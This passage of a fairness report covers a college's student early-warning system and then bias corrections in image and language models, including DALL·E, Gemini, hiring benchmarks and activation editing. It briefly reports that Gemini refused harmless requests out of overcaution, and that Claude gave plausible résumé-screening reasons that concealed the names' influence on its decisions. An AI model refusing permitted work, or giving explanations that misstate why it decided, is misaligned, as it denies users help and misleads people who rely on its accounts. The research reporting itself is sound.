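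It is also unclear what counts as favouring a student here. If a flag is mainly a stigma, domestic students were worse off from the start, because the model needlessly flagged four times as large a share of successful domestic students as of successful international students. If a flag mainly brings help, struggling international students were worse off, because the model missed more of them, and a method that "favours" them by predicting they will succeed takes help away. *Inside the Black Box* (2023), a study of success predictions for US college students, makes the related point that a model biased against a disadvantaged group may bring that group more support when colleges use the predictions to offer help.

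On that view, the "misdirected" reject option did some good. It added roughly 450 struggling domestic students to advisers' lists and removed about 50 struggling international students from them. But it also flagged about 600 more domestic students who would have succeeded anyway. A college has to decide how much being flagged helps or harms a student before it can tell which group a correction should favour.

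### Students in very small groups

The smallest gender category, "unknown", had 154 students in the full data and 42 in the test set. It combined non-binary students, those who preferred not to state their gender and those whose record was blank. The rates imply that 18 of the 42 succeeded and that the model correctly predicted success for 12 of them, or 67%. It did so for 97% of the women who succeeded and 93% of the men.

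The reject option changed the predictions for four of these students from failure to success, and one of the four completed the programme. To favour this group, the method also flagged 1,684 extra women and men near the cut-off. The bias-score method correctly predicted success for all 18 students who succeeded, but it missed 16 struggling students in the group, up from 7. Decoupled classifiers had too little data to learn anything specific to the group. With fewer than 20 students to learn from, the code would have flagged every one of them.

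McConvey and colleagues conclude that no method served this group. They are right about needless flags, but the uncorrected model missed a smaller share of struggling students in this group than among women or men, finding 17 of the 24.

With so few people, the 95% interval for the 67% figure runs from 43% to 88%. That is below the rates for women and men, but the interval is far too wide to rank the methods. Ferrara proposes that auditors calculate the smallest gap they could detect in a group of a given size, and calls the range below it a "no-power zone", where they cannot tell from the data whether a model is unfair. A college in that position could have advisers read the files of all 42 students.

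### How far the results reach

The study covers one college and simulates the vendor. The researchers could not compare the replica's predictions with those of the system in use, so they expect the general patterns, but not the exact rates, to carry over to other colleges. The replica was probably a favourable case, because they balanced its training data in a way a vendor might not.

They also wrote their own versions of the six methods and adapted several of them. For example, GetFair was designed to adjust a model's settings, but here it could change only the cut-off. The results are therefore evidence about these versions. None of the six was the equalised-odds method that did best on US census data.

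The records leave out race and disability, and only 47% of students had stated whether they were the first in their family to attend college. Some past students had received support because of earlier warnings, which may have changed their outcomes. The study also could not observe how advisers or students respond to a flag.

### Responsibility for what a contract rules out

It is harder to say who chose an intervention when a contract leaves only output adjustments than when a person picks the reject option over another method and can be asked why. In *This is not a data problem* (2024), McConvey and Guha report interviews with 33 people at the same college, which builds its warning system on DataRobot, an automated machine learning platform. A director on the advising side said that advisers "own the project" but that the college's data team "own the mathematics", and trusted that team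 to check for bias. The data team relied on the platform's automatic checks, and one of its members did not know why the college had chosen the platform.

The interviews also show that the college had more options than the simulation allowed. Its staff could not change the algorithms, but they set the target and chose the features. They could have stopped counting transfers as failures, much as the makers of a US health-care score improved it by predicting illness instead of cost. The college therefore cannot put all the responsibility on the vendor. The simulation is a better match for a finished product, where the buyer cannot make these choices, than for this platform.

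Buyers of finished products have less control and often little information. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees in seven cities. Some had asked vendors for accuracy figures by demographic group and been refused. Cheap or free tools often skipped the usual purchasing process, so the city accepted the vendor's terms unchanged. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 fact sheets that vendors had filled in for US public agencies. Of these, 21 gave no performance results, and 22 disclosed little or nothing about training data. One vendor, asked about performance, reported how much time its product saved on writing reports.

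Officials can sometimes refuse to buy a system. In one city, an official cancelled a purchase after the vendor called basic performance information "proprietary". City policy required a review of AI systems, and she had the authority to act on the review. Elsewhere, reviewers had no power over the final decision, and purchases went ahead even when vendors fell short of the city's standards.

Responsibility should depend on what each party could know and change. A vendor that withholds error rates by group should answer for preventing the buyer from judging the system. Senior officials should answer for signing the contract and for giving reviewers no power to block it. An adviser who sees only a red, yellow or green label can do little about these decisions. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) points out that a chain of decisions can produce injustice even when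 nobody in it is to blame, but it still treats data scientists and decision-makers as responsible for the social consequences. This is reasonable if responsibility means a duty to fix the problem, which people can have without having caused it.

### Responsibility for a software default

The rule that the smallest group is disadvantaged came from the researchers' own code. IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit (AIF360) instead requires the user to name the disadvantaged group, according to the documentation for its reject option. The default criterion there is demographic parity to within five percentage points. Another version of the method in AIF360 works only with two groups, so a college with four age categories would have to merge some of them.

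Making users name the group is better than guessing it, because the software's developers cannot know the college. But it helps only if users think about their answer. In *☑ Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) asked 30 practitioners to build a model to predict hospital readmissions. The ten with no practical experience of fairness methods then took a short tutorial on a toolkit and did a second, similar task. The tutorial helped them start discussing unfair outputs and trade-offs between criteria. But many practitioners used the toolkit uncritically, for example by computing every measure without asking what it meant.

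| Experience with fairness methods | Took the toolkit at face value |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 10 |
| Some | 4 of 9 |
| Extensive | 2 of 11 |

The groups are small, and experienced people may differ in other ways. Those who judged measures by the case at hand had often learned about fairness from researchers or colleagues in other fields, while many who had learned mainly from code did not judge measures this way. One practitioner said fairness is "just a small checkbox" for many companies.

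Employers' priorities also matter. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), 16 of 26 practitioners put a product's functional features ahead of fairness, and eight had little or no fairness evaluation. A person with no time to question a default will usually keep it. Whoever wrote the default then has more influence than they may have intended, and the manager who allowed no time shares responsibility for the result.

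Colleges that can adjust only a model's outputs may also have less well-maintained software to choose from. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) found that developers had maintained only 32% of the 62 open-source fairness tools it examined in the previous year. In-processing was the most common approach among the maintained tools, while post-processing was more common among the abandoned ones.

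The people affected by these choices seldom help make them. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) notes that data scientists usually pick both the fairness measure and the attribute that defines the groups. McConvey and colleagues suggest student boards with authority over fairness criteria. Such a board could say whether students experience a flag as help or as a stigma.

### Whether adjusting outputs is worth doing

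Critics of the whole approach argue that it does not address the causes of the gaps. McConvey and colleagues trace the gaps at the college to its admissions policies, to advising designed around students who come straight from school, and to forms that assume two genders. A new cut-off changes none of these. In *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust*, Balch (2024) argues more broadly that "reformism", the practice of fine-tuning algorithms to be fairer, fails because it ignores who holds power over the systems. Balch argues that control of these systems should move from economic interests to the people who use them.

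Other critics draw a different conclusion from the same starting point. According to *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), supporters of "affirmative" algorithms think that merely fair ones obscure background injustice, and that a system should actively correct for it. A college could act on this view by adjusting outputs, such as by flagging more students from a group that has had too little support. The structural critique can therefore be a reason to use the method more boldly as well as a reason against it.

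The reply to the critics is that an adviser has a list to work through this month, and a student who starts in September gains nothing from a contract that the college renegotiates three years later. Background injustice may even make the correction more urgent. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) describes Lazar and Stone's view that a gap in error rates matters more morally the deeper the injustice the worse-off group already faces. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) gives group criteria a more modest role, as a practical way to look for signs of structural injustice. A college can use them this way without enforcing any.

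This reply works only if the adjustment helps, and the Ontario results are more encouraging about this than the study's title suggests. When the reject option favoured domestic students, the gap between the two groups' shares of struggling students missed fell from 12.5 percentage points to 3.7, and the gap in needless flags almost closed. The adjusted outputs identified about 280 more struggling international students but missed about 510 more domestic ones. Part of that net loss came from flagging about 300 fewer students overall, and a college could use those places to help more of the students it would otherwise miss. Adjusting outputs can therefore make error rates much more equal, though here some students lost help they would have had.

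It is unclear how much being on the list helps a student. McConvey and colleagues cite a lack of good evidence that these systems reduce dropout, and research finding that more capacity to help can do more good than better targeting. Hiring advisers would be a "structural intervention" in the sense that *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* takes from Ben Green's work, because it changes what happens after a prediction. The college would need money to do this, but not the vendor's permission.

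The critics' most serious worry is that a better-looking dashboard will weaken the pressure for such changes. This is plausible, especially where a college must show funders that it is accountable, but it remains a hypothesis because the study simulated the methods on past records and did not observe any college using them this way. A college could guard against it by publishing the number of struggling students missed in each group next to its fairness measure, and by asking for audit and retraining rights when the contract is up for renewal.

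## Language and image models corrected by prompt, training or internal edit

A college that buys a finished early-warning system can often adjust only its outputs. A company that uses a general-purpose language or image model can also change the prompt, meaning the instructions and questions given to the model. But choosing a fairness criterion for such a model is harder, because the same model may draw soldiers, screen job applicants and answer questions about the law, and treating groups alike suits some of these tasks better than others.

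### From three stages to five places

The survey *Deconstructing The Ethics of Large Language Models* (2024) keeps the three usual stages of pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing, and adds intra-processing for methods that act while a trained model is producing an answer. It groups prompts with pre-processing, although people write most prompts after training. If prompts are counted separately, there are in practice five places to intervene.

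| Place | Nearest traditional stage | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter or reweight the training data | Pre-processing | The model's developer |
| Fine-tune the model | In-processing | The developer, or anyone with a copy of the model |
| Write instructions into the prompt | None | Anyone who uses the model |
| Edit the model's internal activations | None | The developer, or anyone with a copy of the model |
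| Filter or change the outputs | Post-processing | The developer, or the company using the model |

A data filter can cause a fairness problem even if it has nothing to do with fairness. In 2022 OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data of its image generator DALL·E 2. The filters reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. When asked for "a ceo", a test model trained on the unfiltered data drew more men than women, and one trained on the filtered data drew almost only men. OpenAI corrected this by giving each remaining image the weight

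w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

where a second model estimates how likely it is that such an image came from each dataset. This brought both words to within 1% of their original frequency. The weights that Amsterdam used for its welfare check aim at equal base rates, whereas OpenAI's aim at the mix of images before filtering, in which chief executives were still mostly men. The two developers used much the same technique to pursue different ideas of a fair dataset.

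Fine-tuning continues the training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples, often answers that human raters preferred. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) describes versions that add a fairness penalty to the training goal, much as adversarial debiasing does. A developer can also fine-tune on people's preferences without specifying a fairness criterion, in which case the result depends on what the raters liked and which groups the examples mentioned.

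OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes corrections at several stages. Developers filtered the training data, and classifiers checked the finished images. By default, the model mostly drew people who looked white, young and female, so OpenAI had ChatGPT rewrite vague requests to describe more varied people. OpenAI scored several versions on how closely they matched the behaviour it wanted. New instructions for ChatGPT raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and a second rewriting step raised it to as much as 77.1. OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0 because of speed, performance and user experience, even though it matched the intended behaviour less closely. It was explicit about its value judgement, acknowledging that it had "consciously chosen" to show more diverse groups and that the result might not match the population of any actual place.

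### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024 Google gave its chatbot Gemini the ability to generate images of people. It paused the feature within about three weeks, after users received historically inaccurate pictures. These included racially diverse Nazis, the opening example in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025).

Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave Google's explanation. The company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want players of only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan does not specify whether the tuning changed the model or the prompts it received, and either could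 have produced equally wrong pictures.

Raghavan names no fairness criterion, but the behaviour resembles demographic parity applied to pictures. In a simplified version with four ethnic groups, the system would follow the rule

P(person drawn belongs to group g) = 25%, for every group and every request

Under this rule, every group appears equally often as doctors, footballers and judges. That is a reasonable default when a user asks for a footballer and gives no other details. But the rule applies whatever the user requests, so a prompt for "German soldiers in 1943" produces images that misrepresent who served.

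*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) found that two methods of making image models show more diversity reduced the accuracy of historical scenes by 11.03% on average. As a remedy, it proposes adding facts about the people involved to the model's instructions.

Historical facts can show how to correct a picture of the US Founding Fathers, but they help less with ordinary requests such as "a surgeon". Suppose that 30% of a country's surgeons are women, but only 10% of those in the training pictures are. An uncorrected model might draw women 10% of the time. A developer could aim for 30%, to match the profession, or 50%, to show that anyone can join it. Accuracy is a reason to reject 10%, but the choice between 30% and 50% depends on what the pictures are for.

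### When treating groups alike is a mistake

Wang and colleagues argue that fairness research too often treats any distinction between groups as unfair. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring group membership. But the correct answers to some questions depend on group membership. For example, the US military draft has applied to men but not women, and a synagogue may limit its search for an executive director to Jews. Wang and colleagues call the ability to recognise such cases difference awareness.

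They separate descriptive questions, which have factual answers, from normative ones, which depend on values. One normative question asks whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black or white Americans as management analysts, or whether neither group needs one. Each of their eight benchmarks has 1,000 questions where the answer key favours distinguishing between groups and 1,000 where it favours treating them alike. They use two scores:

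difference awareness = A / 1,000

contextual awareness = A / (A + W)

Here A is the number of questions in the first set for which the model picks the right group, and W is the number in the second set for which it wrongly picks a group. A model that always treats groups alike gets 0 for difference awareness. A model that picks the right group for every question in the first set but also picks a group for every question in the second gets 1 for difference awareness and 0.5 for contextual awareness.

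GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on older fairness benchmarks but seldom above 0.75 on benchmarks of difference awareness, the ability to recognize differences between groups when they are relevant. Telling models to be unbiased lowered difference awareness in nearly every case, even on factual questions. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation might give the opposite answer after this instruction.

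On factual questions, such an answer is wrong. The normative benchmarks are more disputable, because the answers marked correct support extra recruitment of Black Americans in occupations where they are underrepresented. Someone who opposes affirmative action would get a low score even if they understood every question. Wang and colleagues accept that people may reject some of these values, and suggest that users pick the benchmarks relevant to their purpose.

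Their main point, which does not depend on the answer key, is that answering "no additional effort is needed for either group" takes a side in the dispute, just as supporting the effort does. A developer who instructs a model to treat groups identically has therefore made a substantive choice. In a real conversation, the model could describe the disagreement instead, but the multiple-choice format does not allow this.

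Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the four normative benchmarks in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* They suspected that models default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule, so they tried a prompt that has the model first decide whether group membership is relevant, then answer the question. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna on affirmative action.

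| Prompt | Difference awareness | Correct on all 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 76.8% | 60.4% |
| Model reconsiders its first answer (average of three prompts) | 24.8% | 57.7% |
| Two steps | 89.7% | 51.9% |
| Two steps, with the correct first step supplied | 91.6% | 85.9% |

Of the three prompts in the second row, one only repeated the question and the other two asked for an unbiased answer. Difference awareness fell below 7% with two of the three. With the two-step prompt, the model instead judged group membership relevant too often, in 96.7% of cases, although the answer key marks it relevant in half. Its overall accuracy was close to the 50% it would get by always favouring the disadvantaged group.

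The last row suggests that the model can apply a principle well once someone tells it which principle fits the case. Choosing the principle is harder, and people disagree about it. The test allowed only one-word answers, so a model that could write out its reasoning might do better.

### The same résumé under two names

Equal treatment has wide support in résumé screening. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models real résumés from information technology and asked whether to interview each candidate. They changed only the names and pronouns, to signal a Black or white man or woman. This tests a form of individual fairness, but not whether interview rates are equal across groups of real applicants, whose résumés may differ because of unequal schooling.

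Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. One prohibited discrimination in favour of historically disadvantaged groups as well as against them. When the prompt contained little beyond the résumé and the instruction, the racial gap in interview rates was close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include.

| Setting for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | Racial gap in interview rates |
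|---|---|
| Simple prompt, yes-or-no answer | Near zero |
| With Meta's name, locations and company culture | 6 to 9 points |
| The same, with brief reasoning before the answer | None measurable |
| The same, with reasoning and a limit to the top 10% of candidates | The gap returned |

With the Meta details, the gap for Mistral's 24B model rose from 2 to 11 points. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were usually smaller. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description of itself caused the gaps, but similar gaps remained after they deleted it.

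The models' stated reasons did not reveal that names affected their decisions. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one pair, it accepted "Tamika Williams", saying her technical skills would transfer from the military, and rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly citing his military background. An employer who read each explanation separately would find both plausible.

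### Editing race and gender out of the model

Because instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks changed how four open models process a résumé. As a model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers edited these in four steps:

1. They ran the model on invented texts that signalled different races or genders, and calculated the average activations for each group at each layer.
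2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's. After adjusting for how much each number normally varies, this gave a direction that represents the difference between the groups.
3. They found the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. While the model read a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint, at every layer and for every piece of text.

If v is the list of activations, u the direction (with length 1) and b the midpoint, the edited activations are

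v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Suppose texts with white-sounding names average 3 along the race direction and texts with Black-sounding names average 1. The edit moves a résumé at 3.4 and another at 0.9 to the midpoint, 2, and leaves the components of their activations at right angles to that direction unchanged.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. It also worked when the clue to race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college, a clue that would remain after deleting names. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

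However, the edit also changed how many people got interviews in the realistic setting.

| Model | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to removing bias, but that cannot fully explain the last row. If the groups are equal in size, closing a 12-point racial gap by raising the lower rate adds only 6 points to the average, and closing a gender gap of the same size would add at most 6 more. The rate rose by 13.5 points, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient overall. An employer with 1,000 applicants would interview 135 more people after editing this model and 68 fewer after editing Mistral's.

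An employer that can use a model only through a vendor's website or programming interface cannot make this edit. Anyone who can must choose which attributes to remove, and Karvonen and Marks covered only race (Black and white) and gender (male and female). The edit also makes the model treat groups the same, which suits résumé screening but might do harm if the same model had to answer questions about the military draft. None of these studies tested that combination.

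### What newer audits found

In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). The same paper, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, audited 14 language models and found that most recent ones favoured Black applicants and women. For each model, it compared 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in having a typically Black or white name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points, while every later model either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points.

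GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap on race or gender. However, the prompts named the firm, job and location without describing the company's culture or limiting how many candidates could pass. Karvonen and Marks found that adding details like these brought the gaps back, so the result doesn't show that the model would treat candidates alike if the prompts were more detailed.

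Fine-tuning seems to cause much of the difference in how language models treat job candidates by race, gender and disability. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations, with race, gender and disability stated on each résumé. The fine-tuned models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In ten comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning, the advantages for women and Black candidates became about five times as large, and the penalty for disability about two and a half times as large.

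These multiples sound worse than they are, because the models had barely responded to qualifications before fine-tuning, and the weight they put on qualifications also grew, by a factor of 3.4 to 4.5. Relative to that weight, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew somewhat, while the penalty for disability shrank.

Wang, Shen and Thaler also examined the safety examples used to fine-tune Olmo-3, a model family with public training data. Examples that argued for disabled people's equal standing were 34% rarer than those about gender and 40% rarer than those about race. A comparison of three groups in one model family cannot prove that this shortage caused the penalty. If it did, the developers prioritised some disadvantaged groups over others by what they left out, probably without discussing it.

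The direction of a gap can also depend on what an employer asks the model to produce. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five mostly older models gave salary estimates that averaged 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male version of a résumé than for the female one. Part of the gap came from wording, since the male versions had descriptions such as "technical" where the female ones had "understanding". With identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. An employer that checked only who gets an interview could miss a pay gap in the opposite direction.

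Prompt instructions remain a weak remedy for bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women in a Japanese setting even when told to disregard names and gender. Changing the surrounding text may help more. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that the wording of a job advert affects how strongly models favour one group, so an employer could try rewriting the advert before looking for a way to change the model. The employer would then have to test the new advert with its intended prompt and model, and again whenever the vendor replaces the model.
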